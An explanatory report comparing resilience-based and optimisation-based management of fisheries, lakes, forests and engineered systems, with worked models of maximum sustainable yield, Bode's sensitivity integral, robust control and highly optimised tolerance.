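# Managing ecological and technological systems for resilience or for optimisation

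## What resilience, balance and optimisation mean

Managing for resilience and managing for optimisation are two ways to run a complex system such as a fishery, a forest, an electricity grid or a bank. Since the 1970s a school of ecologists has argued that managing a system for steady, maximum output makes it fragile, and that managers should keep its natural variation and accept some disturbance. Decision analysts, who study how to choose well under uncertainty, reply that optimisation fails only when its objective or its model leaves something out. The same disagreement has since arisen in finance, supply chains and computing, and recently in debates about what goals to give AI systems.

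A fishery illustrates the dispute. An agency sets its quota at the largest catch that a stock of fish can replace each year. Boats land the same tonnage every season for years without trouble. An ecologist of the resilience school objects that the quota leaves the stock no reserve against a bad winter. A decision analyst objects that the agency solved the wrong problem because it ignored the losses a collapse would cause. Both would lower the quota, but they disagree about why, and about how the agency should manage the next system, which it may understand less well.

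### Two kinds of resilience

The distinction behind the dispute comes from *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), by the ecologist C. S. Holling. Ecologists had been using "stability" for two different properties. Holling kept the word for a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. A system is more stable in this sense if it returns faster and fluctuates less. He used "resilience" for the amount of change a system can absorb while the relationships among its populations persist. He later used the current names in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996), calling the speed of return "engineering resilience" and the size of the disturbance a system can absorb before it shifts to another state "ecological resilience". From here on, "resilience" alone means ecological resilience.

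A ball in a landscape of hollows illustrates the difference between engineering and ecological resilience. The ball's position represents the state of the system, such as the tonnage of fish in a bay, and births, deaths and feeding shape the landscape. The bottom of a hollow is an equilibrium, and all the positions from which the ball returns to that bottom form a basin of attraction. A disturbance pushes the ball uphill. Engineering resilience is how quickly the ball comes back, which depends on the steepness of the sides. Ecological resilience is how far a disturbance can push the ball before it crosses the rim and rolls into a different hollow, which depends mostly on the hollow's width. A narrow hollow with steep sides therefore has high engineering resilience and low ecological resilience.

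*A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology* (Meyer, 2015) describes limits of this picture. The ball has no momentum, so its speed depends only on the slope beneath it. A system that cycles forever, as some predator and prey populations do, cannot always be rolling downhill, so the landscape describes it only loosely. Meyer also shows that speed of return matters for ecological resilience when disturbances repeat. If the ball has not rolled back before the next push, it starts closer to the rim, and a series of small pushes can carry it over.

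Holling's main example was the spruce budworm, an insect of the forests of eastern Canada. It stays very rare for decades, then multiplies when dry years coincide with mature stands of fir, and kills most of the mature fir. Spruce and birch survive the outbreaks, which keep the fir from crowding them out. Because the insect's numbers swing enormously while the community of trees, insects and predators persists, Holling described the forest as highly unstable but highly resilient, and attributed its resilience to its instability. He also cited thirty years of records on Canadian forest insects, in which populations in harsh climates fluctuated more than those in mild climates and coped better with extremes of weather. These records are consistent with the idea that variation builds resilience, but they don't establish that variation is the cause, because the regions differ in many other ways.

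### Alternative stable states and thresholds

A landscape with two hollows represents a system with two alternative stable states, either of which can persist under the same outside conditions. The ridge between the hollows is a threshold. The system recovers from a disturbance unless it is pushed over the ridge, in which case it moves to the other state and stays there.

Shallow lakes and farm ponds are often either clear or green with algae. *From Metaphor to Measurement* (Carpenter, Walker and colleagues, 2001) explains how the same lake can be in either condition, and how each condition maintains itself. Phosphorus from fertiliser and manure feeds algae. When the water contains little phosphorus, oxygen stays high near the lake bed through the summer, and iron in the sediment binds phosphorus and keeps it there. When the water contains a lot of phosphorus, algae grow thickly, sink and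 rot. The rotting uses up the oxygen near the bed, so the iron releases its phosphorus, which feeds more algae.

The amount of phosphorus in the sediment changes slowly and determines which states the lake can settle into. Wherever the lake starts, it returns to clear water if the sediment holds little phosphorus and turns turbid if it holds a great deal. At levels in between, the outcome depends on where the lake starts, and the resilience of the clear state is the smallest amount of extra phosphorus in the water that would push the lake past the threshold. That amount shrinks as phosphorus builds up in the sediment, although the water may look as clean as before.

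Ludwig, Walker and Holling (1997), in *Sustainability, Stability, and Resilience*, compare this loss to placing weights on top of an occupied raft. With each weight, the raft rides lower and the people on board can move about less before it tips, until eventually it flips whatever they do.

A short equation, which Meyer uses, gives the same behaviour in numbers:

dx/dt = μ + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system and μ is an outside condition that changes slowly. At μ = 0 there are stable states at x = −1 and x = 1, with a threshold at 0, so a system in the lower state can recover from a push of just under 1. At μ = 0.3 the distance to the threshold is only about 0.45. Just past μ = 0.385 the lower state disappears and the system jumps to the upper one. Bringing μ back to 0.3, or even to 0, does not undo the jump, because the upper state still exists there. The system drops back only once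 μ falls below −0.385. Mathematicians call this gap between the two jump points hysteresis. The shift is irreversible if physical limits prevent μ from falling far enough. Some lakes would need a negative inflow of phosphorus to clear, which is impossible, so their managers have to try something else, such as dredging the sediment.

### The balance of nature

Many people once believed, and some still do, that undisturbed nature rests at a fixed equilibrium. Ludwig and colleagues point out that a manager who acts on this belief assumes that the system has only one stable state, that it returns to that state however far it is pushed, and that its response is roughly proportional to the push. Under those assumptions, an agency can overfish a stock, then reduce fishing and expect the fish to return.

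Ecologists had several reasons to drop the belief. Holling argued that natural populations are nearly always in transition, because weather, fire and migration keep moving them away from any equilibrium. Fish stocks in the Great Lakes had stayed low after fishing eased. On American rangeland invaded by shrubs and trees, a 17-year experiment found that removing the cattle did not bring the grass back once the trees were dense enough to take most of the moisture. Robert May had also shown mathematically that randomly assembled communities are generally less stable when they have more species, which weakened the hope that nature's variety would keep it stable. Holling admitted that his sample of cases was biased, that few had good long-term records, and that some heavily disturbed systems had recovered completely. His evidence showed that managers cannot take recovery for granted, but not how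 common alternative stable states are.

In the rest of this report, "balance" has the more modest meaning of keeping several quantities within acceptable bounds. For example, a regional government might keep the phosphorus in a lake below one level and farm income above another, even though the system may have no natural tendency to settle within those bounds.

### Optimisation and the maximum sustainable yield

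Optimisation means choosing the action that scores highest on a stated objective, given a model of the system and a set of constraints. In a fishery, the objective might be tonnes of fish landed. The model predicts how each action would affect the stock, and the constraints rule out actions such as a catch larger than the fleet can land. A time horizon sets which years count and how heavily. An agency that counts only this year's catch does best by landing the whole stock. Levin, in *Resilience and Robustness in Ecological Systems* (2018), notes that politicians and chief executives usually discount the future more steeply than the general public does, because they need to show results. A plan that is optimal for one group can therefore be poor for another.

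The standard example in fisheries is maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that a stock can replace year after year. The simplest derivation starts from logistic growth:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the stock in tonnes, r is its growth rate when fish are scarce, and K is the stock that the environment can support. Growth is slow when there are few fish to breed and slow again when the stock is close to K. It peaks where its derivative with respect to N, r − 2rN/K, is zero, which is at N = K/2. Putting K/2 into the growth equation, rN(1 − N/K), gives rK/4. Boats that take rK/4 a year from a stock of K/2 remove exactly what the stock adds.

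Take r = 0.4 a year and K = 1,000 tonnes. The maximum sustainable yield is 100 tonnes a year, from a stock of 500. Suppose the agency makes that a fixed quota. The stock then changes at the rate

dN/dt = 0.4N(1 − N/1,000) − 100 = −0.0004(N − 500)²

A square is never negative, so the stock never grows. A stock above 500 tonnes shrinks towards 500, a stock of exactly 500 holds steady, and a smaller one shrinks to nothing. The decline can be very slow at first. If a bad winter cuts the stock to 450 tonnes, natural growth adds 99 tonnes a year while the boats catch 100. The stock takes 25 years to fall to 400 tonnes, and only another 20 to reach zero. The boats land their full quota throughout those 45 years, so anyone who watches only the catch sees no warning.

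A quota of 90 tonnes is much safer. Growth equals the catch at two stock sizes, about 658 and about 342 tonnes. The upper one is stable, and the lower one is the threshold below which the fishery collapses. From the upper size, the stock can lose up to about 316 tonnes at once and still recover. In general this safety margin is K√(1 − H/M), where H is the quota and M is the maximum sustainable yield. A quota of 99 tonnes still leaves a margin of 100 tonnes. Each extra tonne of quota reduces the margin more as the quota approaches M.

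The agency can also tell the boats to take 20% of whatever stock there is. Then

dN/dt = 0.4N(1 − N/1,000) − 0.2N = 0.2N(1 − N/500)

which is logistic growth towards 500 tonnes. The yearly catch there is again 100 tonnes, the maximum, but now the stock recovers from any level above zero.

| Harvest rule | Resting stock | Catch at rest | Collapse point | Yearly change in a stock of 400 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
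| Fixed quota, 100 tonnes | 500 tonnes, from above only | 100 tonnes | just below 500 tonnes | −4 tonnes |
| Fixed quota, 90 tonnes | about 658 tonnes | 90 tonnes | about 342 tonnes | +6 tonnes |
| Fixed share, 20% of the stock | 500 tonnes | 100 tonnes | none | +16 tonnes |

The harvest rule therefore matters as well as the target. An unfished logistic stock has no collapse point, because any surviving fish bring it back to K. The fixed quota creates one by taking the same amount in bad years as in good ones. Either the fish or the people who live off them have to bear the variation. The 20% rule shifts it to the people, because the catch falls with the stock, and the boats would land only 80 tonnes from a stock of 400.

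The rules also differ in robustness, which means keeping performance up under a specified set of disturbances or errors in the model. Fragility means a large loss from a disturbance or error that the design did not allow for. If K is really 900 tonnes, the stock can never replace more than 90 tonnes a year, so a quota of 100 tonnes destroys it from any starting point. The 20% rule is robust to this error, settling at 450 tonnes of fish and a catch of 90 tonnes a year, but it is fragile to large survey errors. If surveys show twice as many fish as there are, boats that aim for 20% take 40%, which equals r, and the stock dwindles away.

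### The pathology of command and control

Holling wrote in 1973 that it was "at least conceivable" that efforts to secure a maximum sustained yield would make extinctions more likely. He made a stronger claim with Meffe in *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management* (Holling and Meffe, 1996), which gives a general, five-step account of how top-down management fails when it suppresses variation to make output predictable.

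1. Control succeeds. An agency picks one output, such as timber or fish, and suppresses whatever disturbs it, such as fire, insects or flood. Output rises or becomes steadier.
2. Variation falls. The system grows more uniform in space and loses some of its variety of species, ages and behaviour.
3. Resilience falls. Disturbances that the system would once have absorbed can now push it into another state.
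4. Dependence grows. Industry invests on the strength of the steady output, and the public demands more control. The agency cuts research and monitoring to concentrate on efficiency, and so loses touch with what is happening to the system.
5. A shock arrives, and the resource collapses.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that reducing variation reduces resilience, and a grazing example from Holling explains how this might happen. In the grasslands of eastern and southern Africa, wild herds graze hard for a short time and move on. Some of the grasses have deep roots and withstand both grazing and drought. Others grow faster and outcompete them between bouts of grazing, but suffer more in drought. Periodic heavy grazing allows both kinds to persist. When ranchers replace the herds with cattle at a steady, moderate density, the fast-growing grasses always have the advantage, and the land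 becomes more productive for a while. But when a drought comes, too few deep-rooted plants remain to hold soil and water, and woody shrubs can take over.

Holling also looked for a counterexample and found one in warm-blooded animals, which have flourished even though they keep their body temperature within a narrow band close to the lethal limit. Cold-blooded animals on land can survive a range of internal temperatures of about 40 °C, compared with 30 °C for those in water and 20 °C for birds and mammals. From this he concluded that reducing variation "inevitably" reduces resilience in the part of a system under control. Three groups of animals are weak evidence for "inevitably", since they differ in many ways besides how much their temperature varies. The example also shows that tight control does not always end in collapse. Holling explained this by noting that birds and mammals regulate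 heat through five overlapping mechanisms, none of them very efficient, which keep responding to the body's actual temperature. The agencies in his case studies had relied on rigid control and gradually cut themselves off from the systems they controlled. On this account, the way a manager controls a system matters as much as the amount of control.

Cox (2016), in *The pathology of command and control*, argues that the theory's founders stated it so loosely, in ordinary language, that researchers cannot be sure they are testing the same claim. He separates the theory into causal paths, including one in which control suppresses local variation and another in which agencies respond to each failure with more of the same control. He also notes that "command and control" more commonly means regulation as opposed to incentives such as taxes, whereas Holling and Meffe use it to mean excessive central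 control. But if the phrase covers only control that is already excessive, the claim that it causes trouble is true by definition. To test the claim fairly, researchers have to measure the control separately, for example by how much it reduced the variation in a population, and then check whether resilience fell.

Holling and Meffe's "Golden Rule" is that managers should try to "retain critical types and ranges of natural variation" to keep a system resilient. A forester who follows this rule would let some fires burn, but would still have to find out which types, sizes and frequencies of fire are critical.

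The resilience school responds to that kind of ignorance with adaptive management, which treats each policy as an experiment and revises it from the results. The term first appeared in a 1978 book, and Holling and Sundstrom (2015), in *Adaptive Management, a Personal History*, describe policies that partly deliver products and partly test the causes of uncertainty. An agency that could not tell whether r was 0.3 or 0.4 might fish two similar bays at different rates and compare the stocks, instead of applying its best guess to both. The difference matters because, at r = 0.3 and K = 1,000 tonnes, the maximum sustainable yield is 75 tonnes and a quota of 90 would destroy the stock. Holling and Sundstrom concede that attempts to use the method often succeed only in part. They report that politics among the four levels of government stopped the experiments in the Florida Everglades.

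### Two other positions

Decision analysts accept that a fixed quota of 100 tonnes is a bad policy, but they deny that its failure is evidence against optimisation. The agency maximised the average catch in a model without bad winters and gave no weight to collapse. If it had included random variation in the model and the loss of the fishery in the objective, the same method would have led to a lower quota or a catch limit that changes with the size of the stock. On this view, an agency should keep variation where the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and the Golden Rule is at best a useful shortcut.

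Others would set bounds and optimise inside them. The bounds define a safe operating space, a range of conditions within which the system is unlikely to cross a known threshold. In the fishery, an agency might require a stock of at least 650 tonnes and then take the largest steady catch this allows, 91 tonnes a year. The bound is mathematically like any other constraint, but it commits the agency to keeping at least 650 tonnes even when a model predicts that the extra catch from a smaller stock would outweigh the added risk. The value of that commitment depends on how much people trust the model near the threshold and whether they know where the threshold is.

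### Resilience of what, to what

Resilience is not good in itself. Carpenter and colleagues point out that polluted water supplies and dictatorships can be highly resilient. A lake manager wants to reduce the resilience of the lake's present state if the water is turbid and increase it if the water is clear. Carpenter and colleagues therefore ask anyone who claims that a system is resilient to specify resilience "of what to what", meaning which state of the system they have in mind and which disturbances it can absorb.

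Whether a system is resilient also depends on the period and geographical scale considered. Iron axes helped early farming societies clear forest and grow more food, until they had cleared so much that fallow periods could no longer restore the soil. The axes made those societies more resilient at first but less resilient later. Similarly, a region that survives drought on supplies from the rest of the country is resilient only with that help, and if many regions rely on it at once, the whole country may be at risk.

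Because of these questions, the resilience school has more in common with its critics than its language suggests. Levin observes that a manager must first decide what to preserve, and that for natural systems there is no unequivocal way to do so. One person values a particular species, while another values clean water and would accept different species that kept it clean. Managing for resilience requires choosing between such aims, just as optimising requires choosing an objective. The two sides still disagree about how much a manager can safely claim to know about such things as the shape of the basin, the position of its edge and the size of the next shock.

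## Mathematical results on control and fragility

Holling and Meffe drew their account of command and control from case studies. Engineers and physicists have reached related conclusions mathematically, from assumptions that a reader can check. In their models, control often protects a system against one kind of disturbance by exposing it to another. The degree of exposure depends on what the manager knows and is trying to maximise.

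### Bode's integral

The oldest of these results concerns feedback, in which a controller measures a system and acts on the measurements. A thermostat uses feedback, as does an agency that sets each year's quota from the latest survey. The engineer Hendrik Bode, who worked on feedback amplifiers in the 1940s, found that feedback cannot reduce fluctuations at every frequency at once.

Engineers treat any fluctuating record as a sum of waves, some of which take decades to rise and fall while others reverse every year. At each frequency, the sensitivity S has a magnitude |S| equal to the wave's size with control divided by its size without control. Control damps the wave if |S| is below 1 and amplifies it if |S| is above 1. It multiplies the wave's variance, or average squared deviation, by |S|².

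*Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) proves the result for systems that change in discrete time steps. The proof assumes that the system is linear, meaning that it responds in proportion to each push, and that it is stable with or without control. It also assumes that the controller can respond to a disturbance only after at least one step. Under these assumptions, the average of ln|S| over all frequencies cannot fall below zero. A controller that halves the waves in one half of the frequency range must therefore, on average, at least double them in the other half. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down one part of a waterbed raises another.

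A small example shows the trade. Let d(t) be the amount by which a fish stock would differ from its target in year t if nobody intervened. The manager adds fish equal to 0.6 times last year's natural deviation (or removes them, if that deviation was negative), so the actual deviation is

y(t) = d(t) + 0.6 d(t − 1)

Engineers write a one-step delay as 1/z, so S(z) = 1 + 0.6/z. This rule makes sense if good and bad years tend to alternate. When the natural deviation goes from +10 to −10 tonnes, the manager adds 6 tonnes and the stock ends up 4 tonnes below target. Yearly alternation is the fastest fluctuation that yearly data can contain, and the rule cuts its variance to 0.4² = 0.16 of the uncontrolled value. But if the natural deviation stays at +10 tonnes for years, the manager keeps adding 6 tonnes and the stock stays 16 tonnes above target. The variance of the slowest fluctuations rises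 to 1.6² = 2.56 times its uncontrolled value.

Between these extremes,

|S|² = 1.36 + 1.2 cos ω

where the frequency ω runs from 0 for the slowest wave to π for the fastest. The rule damps waves shorter than about 3.3 years, which make up 40% of the frequency range, and amplifies all the others. The average of ln|S| is exactly zero. If each year's natural deviation is independent of the last, all frequencies contribute equally to the variance, and the total variance rises to 1.36 times its uncontrolled value.

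The proof takes only a few steps. For a linear system of this kind, S is a fraction:

S(z) = (z − p₁)(z − p₂)… / (z − q₁)(z − q₂)…

Each p describes one component of the response before the manager closes the feedback loop. The component shrinks from step to step if |p| is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Each q does the same for the system under control. As z runs over all frequencies, the average of ln|z − p| is zero if |p| is at most 1, and ln|p| otherwise. Successful control keeps every |q| below 1, so the denominator contributes nothing to the average. If every |p| is also below 1, the numerator contributes nothing either and the average is zero. An unstable controller adds a positive term, so the average can rise above zero but not fall below it. The delay rules out a constant factor in front of the fraction, which would damp every frequency if it were below 1.

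An unstable system is harder to control. Emami-Naeini and de Roover analyse a magnetic levitation device in which a small error grows by about 22% at each step without control. The average of ln|S| is then ln 1.22, or about 0.2, so amplification must outweigh damping whatever the controller does. A manager who tries to keep a fish stock close to a threshold faces a similar difficulty, because deviations there also grow if left alone.

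### How far the theorem reaches

Within the limit set by Bode's integral, a manager can still greatly reduce total variance by choosing which frequencies to amplify. Suppose that each year's natural deviation is 0.8 times last year's plus a fresh random shock, so that good years tend to follow good years. The manager can cancel the predictable part by removing 0.8 times last year's deviation, which gives S(z) = 1 − 0.8/z. Only the fresh shock remains, and the total variance falls to 36% of its uncontrolled value. The average of ln|S| is still zero. The rule multiplies the variance of the slowest fluctuations by 0.04 and that of the fastest by 3.24. Total variance falls because this disturbance contains little fast variation.

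The same rule does badly if the pattern of disturbance changes, because it depends on that pattern to predict deviations. Control would raise the total variance of the natural deviations by 64% if they became independent from year to year, and would more than triple it if they began to alternate. No rule of this kind can reduce the total variance of independent shocks, because the manager learns of each shock only after it has struck, and past shocks do not help predict the next one.

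In continuous time, where the controller acts at every instant, the theorem needs a stronger condition on the delay. In a companion paper, Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019) explain that the loop's response must fade quickly enough at high frequencies. In a loop they analyse that does not meet this condition, the damping outweighs the amplification. Even where the condition holds, a designer can in principle spread the amplification thinly over an unlimited range of high frequencies, but this is rarely practical because it requires equipment that reacts extremely fast. The engineer Gunter Stein describes the limit as the "conservation of sensitivity dirt", meaning that a designer can shift the amplification to other frequencies but cannot eliminate it.

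Better information can let an agency avoid the limit. With a reliable forecast of a bad spawning year, it can cut the quota before the stock falls. If forecasts allowed it to cancel half of every disturbance as it arrived, |S| would be 0.5 at every frequency and no fluctuation would grow. The theorem also doesn't limit the effects of changing the system itself. It applies to a given fishery with and without feedback, so it doesn't determine whether restoring a spawning ground would make the stock steadier at all frequencies.

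Most importantly for ecology, the theorem covers only linear systems, which cannot have two separate stable states with a threshold between them. It therefore concerns the size of fluctuations, not ecological resilience. Bigger slow fluctuations might carry a real stock over a threshold, and in some nonlinear models damping short-term variance does cause collapse, but Bode's integral does not establish this. The integral does support part of Holling and Meffe's account, since it proves that steadier output over short periods can mean larger swings over long ones. A decision analyst can accept this and treat the integral as one more constraint on what control can achieve.

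### Robust control of a fishery

The manager in these examples knows exactly how the system works. Robust control is a branch of engineering that deals with cases where the model may be wrong. The designer specifies how wrong it might be, for instance that K, the stock the environment can support, could be anywhere between 700 and 1,300 tonnes, and looks for a rule that performs acceptably throughout that range.

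Anderies and colleagues (2007) applied this method to the Gordon-Schaefer model, which adds fishing effort, the price of fish and the cost of fishing to the logistic growth model behind the maximum sustainable yield. The policy that maximises discounted profit in this model brings the stock to a target level and keeps it there. Nobody fishes when the stock is below the target, the whole fleet fishes when it is above, and the catch equals the stock's growth when it is at the target. They found that this policy can be very sensitive to errors in the parameters. They then compared a large class of alternatives and found even mild robustness hard to achieve. Policies that were more robust to errors in biological parameters were less robust to errors in economic ones.

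The fishery from the previous section, with r = 0.4 a year and K = 1,000 tonnes, illustrates both findings. Suppose fish sell for $1,000 a tonne and catching each 1% of the stock costs $1,000 a year. If the agency does not discount future profits, the most profitable stock is 550 tonnes. The fleet catches 18% of it, or 99 tonnes, each year and earns an annual profit of $81,000.

Now suppose that K is really 700 tonnes. A stock of 550 tonnes then adds only 47 tonnes a year, so a catch of 99 tonnes soon pushes it below the target. The agency closes the fishery, leaving the boats idle until the stock recovers, then reopens it and sees the stock fall again. This cycle repeats because the agency has the wrong value for K.

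An agency could avoid this by adjusting the catch smoothly to hold the stock at its target, whatever the true value of K, but it would still have to choose the target. The table compares the yearly profit from a target of 550 tonnes, the apparent optimum, with the profit from a target of 400 tonnes.

| Target stock | Model correct | K really 700 tonnes | Price 30% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 tonnes | $81,000 | $38,600 | $51,300 |
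| 400 tonnes | $72,000 | $51,400 | $43,200 |

The lower target protects the fleet against the error in K, because a stock of 400 tonnes still grows fairly well when K is 700. The lower target does worse than the higher one if the price falls, because the fleet must work harder to catch each tonne from a smaller stock. This calculation is much simpler than the analysis by Anderies and colleagues, but it shows how protection against biological error can reduce protection against economic error.

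A policy that makes the fleet's profit robust does not necessarily benefit the fish. The target that protects profit against an error in K leaves 150 tonnes fewer fish, and if the stock had a threshold, it would be closer to it. Robustness is also not valuable in itself. A total fishing ban is perfectly robust but useless to the fleet, because profit is zero for every value of K and every price.

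In *Robust fisheries management strategies under deep uncertainty*, Conradt, Funk and colleagues (2024) used a more detailed model to project the North Sea cod stock under 40,000 combinations of fishing levels, emission scenarios and assumptions about how many young fish survive to join the stock. They also found no strategy that was fully robust to the uncertainty about the model and the future climate. They propose that managers instead weigh the risks to the stock against the risks to profit.

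Robust control can call for stronger intervention when the main danger is drift. In *Environmental Policy Under Model Uncertainty*, Funke and Paetz (2007) studied a policymaker who wants to stabilise the carbon content of the atmosphere but fears that the model is wrong. In their simple linear model, this fear leads the policymaker to respond more aggressively to changes in atmospheric carbon and to cut emissions further. Holling's examples, by contrast, mostly concern managers who intervened too much.

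### Trading robustness against resilience

Robustness can also trade off against ecological resilience. In *Linking resilience and robustness and uncovering their trade-offs in coupled infrastructure systems*, Homayounfar, Muneepeerakul and colleagues (2018) cite the fishery analysis by Anderies and colleagues as evidence that making a system robust to some disturbances almost always reduces its performance and is likely to make it more vulnerable to others. They look for a similar trade-off in a model of a community that shares infrastructure such as irrigation canals.

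Officials in this model choose a tax rate and the share of revenue that goes into maintenance. If they keep too little for themselves, they leave and the system collapses, but if they keep too much, the canals decay and the system becomes unstable. Homayounfar and colleagues measured resilience as the community's distance from the nearer of these two boundaries, collapse or instability. They repeated the calculation for 10,000 combinations of the resource's renewal rate and the wage farmers could earn elsewhere. A policy's resilience score was its average resilience over all the combinations. Its robustness score was the average over only the combinations with below-average resilience, so it measured resilience in unfavourable conditions.

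No policy scored highest on both resilience and robustness, but the policies that scored high on each were similar, with moderate taxes and moderate maintenance. The conflict therefore arises mainly when choosing among policies that already do fairly well on both, so it is less serious than "trade-off" may suggest.

A robust design can also fail when a disturbance falls outside the set the designer considered. In *Resilient Control*, Chamon, Amice and colleagues (2020) propose a controller that relaxes its own requirements in such a case. For example, a vehicle with damaged motors might cross a risky area that it would normally avoid. They call this ability to adapt "resilience", a different meaning from Holling's. The controller relaxes a requirement until the improvement in performance no longer justifies further violation, and it allows larger violations for unlikely disturbances. Chamon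 and colleagues prove that this design and a robust design optimise different objectives. They recommend using both, since some requirements are too critical to relax.

Their result gives the decision analysts some support, because it writes a form of resilience as an optimisation problem that a computer can solve. The designer must still supply the probability of each disturbance and the cost of each violation. A manager who does not know these numbers could try to learn them while managing, as advocates of adaptive management recommend. *Learning under uncertainty* develops controllers that adjust themselves in this way to conserve populations, and describes highly robust control tools for conservation and resource management as "arguably a research gap".

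### Highly optimised tolerance

Bode's integral concerns one controller acting on one linear system, but many designed systems, such as power grids, are large networks in which a small fault can spread. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, argue that optimisation makes such systems perform well and withstand the disturbances their designers anticipated, but leaves them extremely sensitive to design flaws and unexpected disturbances.

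Carlson and Doyle illustrate the idea with an imaginary forest on a square grid. Each square holds a tree or stays empty. One spark then lands, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it through neighbouring squares. A forester knows how likely the spark is to land on each square and wants to maximise the yield, which is the average share of squares that still hold trees afterwards.

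If the forester plants at random, the yield rises with the density of trees up to a critical point. Beyond that point, most trees join into one huge cluster, a single spark can burn the whole cluster, and the yield drops. A forester who can choose where each tree goes does much better. Carlson and Doyle started with an empty grid of 32 by 32 squares and added trees one at a time, always on the square that raised the expected yield most. This produced a dense forest with a yield above 0.9, divided by lines of empty squares that acted as firebreaks. The firebreaks were close together where sparks were likely and far apart where sparks were rare.

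Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, derive the best patch size with a formula. Let s be the area of a patch as a share of the forest, and p the density of sparks at that place. A larger patch loses more trees when a spark lands in it, but needs less firebreak for its area. On a flat forest, the expected loss per unit of area is

ps + 2b/√s

where b depends on the cost of firebreaks and the shape of the patches. The first term is the expected fire damage and the second is the land given up to firebreaks. The sum is smallest when

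s = (b/p)^(2/3)

A place where sparks are eight times rarer should therefore have patches four times as large.

This formula also determines how often fires of different sizes occur. Only places with a low spark density have large patches, so a fire exceeds size s only if the spark lands where the density is below b/s^(3/2). When the sparks follow a two-dimensional bell curve, the chance of a spark landing where the density is below some value is proportional to that value. Hence

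chance of a fire larger than s ∝ s^(−3/2)

Fire sizes follow a power law, in which fires above a given size are eight times as common as fires above four times that size, at every scale up to the largest patches. Very large fires are rare, but far more common than they would be if fire sizes followed a bell curve. The sparks were distributed on a bell curve, so the long tail of large fires comes from the forester's design.

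A 9,000-hectare forest, half dry and half wet, illustrates this fragility. The forester expects eight of every nine sparks to land in the dry half, so she divides it into 100 patches of 45 hectares and the wet half into 25 patches of 180 hectares. The average fire then burns 60 hectares, a quarter less than the 80 hectares it would burn if the same total length of firebreak divided the forest into equal patches. But if the climate changes and eight of every nine sparks land in the wet half, the average fire burns 165 hectares in the tailored layout and still burns 80 in the uniform one.

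Carlson and Doyle found the same weakness on their grid. When sparks land evenly across a forest designed for sparks that follow a bell curve, large fires become more common than small ones. A single tree growing in a firebreak can also let fire through to the next patch. A randomly planted forest has neither weakness, but it burns more on average and needs a lower density of trees. A designer can protect the forest against flaws or simultaneous sparks by accepting a yield slightly below the maximum, a precaution that Carlson and Doyle describe as common in engineering.

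*Design degrees of freedom and mechanisms for complexity* (Reynolds, Carlson and Doyle, 2002) compares a series of forest models with increasing numbers of adjustable features. When the forester can adjust only the overall density of trees, the best choice is the critical density. Each added feature allows finer patterns of patches but brings further trade-offs between kinds of robustness.

The model is an illustration and does not prove that real systems behave this way. Carlson and Doyle write that it is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system". They name highways, computer networks, power grids and living cells as systems with similar features, but concede that it is hard to measure how much of a real system's behaviour comes from its design. The size distribution of real forest fires also has a much longer tail than the model predicts, since the chance of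 a fire larger than s falls only as s^(−1/2).

### A forester who fears disaster

The forester in Carlson and Doyle's model maximises average yield, which treats one fire of 1,000 hectares as no worse than ten fires of 100. Newman and colleagues argue that this objective is a problem even if every firebreak is perfect and the sparks land exactly as expected. They compare it to a well-known problem in gambling. If a gambler wins 60% of bets at even odds, staking everything each time maximises the expected winnings, which after ten bets are about six times the original money. But the gambler has only a 0.6% chance of winning all ten bets, and otherwise loses everything. Staking a smaller share each time lowers the expected winnings but avoids ruin.

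Newman and colleagues gave the forester the same kind of caution by changing the objective. In place of the average yield, the forester maximises the average of

u(s) = (1 − s)^α / α

where s is the share of the forest that burns and α sets the attitude to risk. At α = 1 the forester cares only about the average loss, as before. Lower values give large losses extra weight. At α = −3, a fire that burns half the forest counts as about 19 times as bad as a fire that burns a tenth, instead of five times. Whenever α is below zero, losing the whole forest counts as infinitely bad.

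The optimal layout now has smaller patches where sparks are rare. Small fires still follow the power law, but large ones are much less common and total losses disappear. Newman and colleagues call the result "constrained optimization with limited deviations". On a grid of 128 by 128 squares with sparks that follow a bell curve, the maximum mean yield was 0.904. Avoiding total losses reduces the yield by less than half a percent, to 0.900, at the milder setting (α = −3), and by just under 2%, to 0.888, at the more cautious one (α = −5).

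This result is good evidence for the decision analysts' position. Both foresters have the same map of sparks and choose the best layout by the same method, but the first forester's objective, maximising yield, gives no special weight to disaster. In this model, that objective causes the large fires, and giving disaster more weight removes most of the danger without any rule to preserve natural variation.

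The cautious design deals less directly with unexpected sparks, because the forester still relies on a map of where sparks will land, and caution does not correct the map. Newman and colleagues conjecture that this design would also cope better with changed sparks and broken firebreaks, because its largest patches are smaller, but they did not test this. As a simple check, suppose the forester limits every patch in the 9,000-hectare forest to 120 hectares and keeps the total length of firebreak the same. The patches in the dry half must then grow from 45 to about 57 hectares. This limit differs from Newman's formula, but it also gives up some average performance to avoid the largest fires.

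| Layout | Largest fire | Average fire, sparks as expected | Average fire, sparks spread evenly | Average fire, dry and wet halves reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored to expected sparks | 180 ha | 60 ha | about 113 ha | 165 ha |
| Tailored, no patch above 120 ha | 120 ha | about 64 ha | about 89 ha | 113 ha |
| Uniform patches | 80 ha | 80 ha | 80 ha | 80 ha |

The limit increases the average damage by 7% if the forester's expectations are right, and reduces the damage by almost a third if they are exactly wrong. In this example, guarding against large losses also gives some protection against a wrong model, as Newman and colleagues conjectured, but the limited layout still loses more than the uniform one once the sparks move.

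Caution causes only a small loss on the 128-by-128 grid, but Newman and colleagues warn that the loss "could certainly be larger" in other models, including a version of the forest in which firebreaks are expensive. The loss also grows with the degree of caution. Reducing the limit in the 9,000-hectare forest from 120 to 80 hectares forces the forester to use the uniform layout, in which a third more forest burns than in the tailored one when the sparks land as expected.

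## Simulations of managed lakes, fisheries and rangelands

Bode's integral covers only linear systems, which have no thresholds. Ecologists usually use simulations to study what control does near a threshold. They write equations for a lake or a fish stock with two alternative stable states, add random shocks, and run the equations for thousands of simulated years under different management rules. Because the results follow from stated assumptions, a simulation can establish that a mechanism is possible, but not how common it is in real systems, since the modeller chose to include the threshold.

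### Damping year-to-year variance

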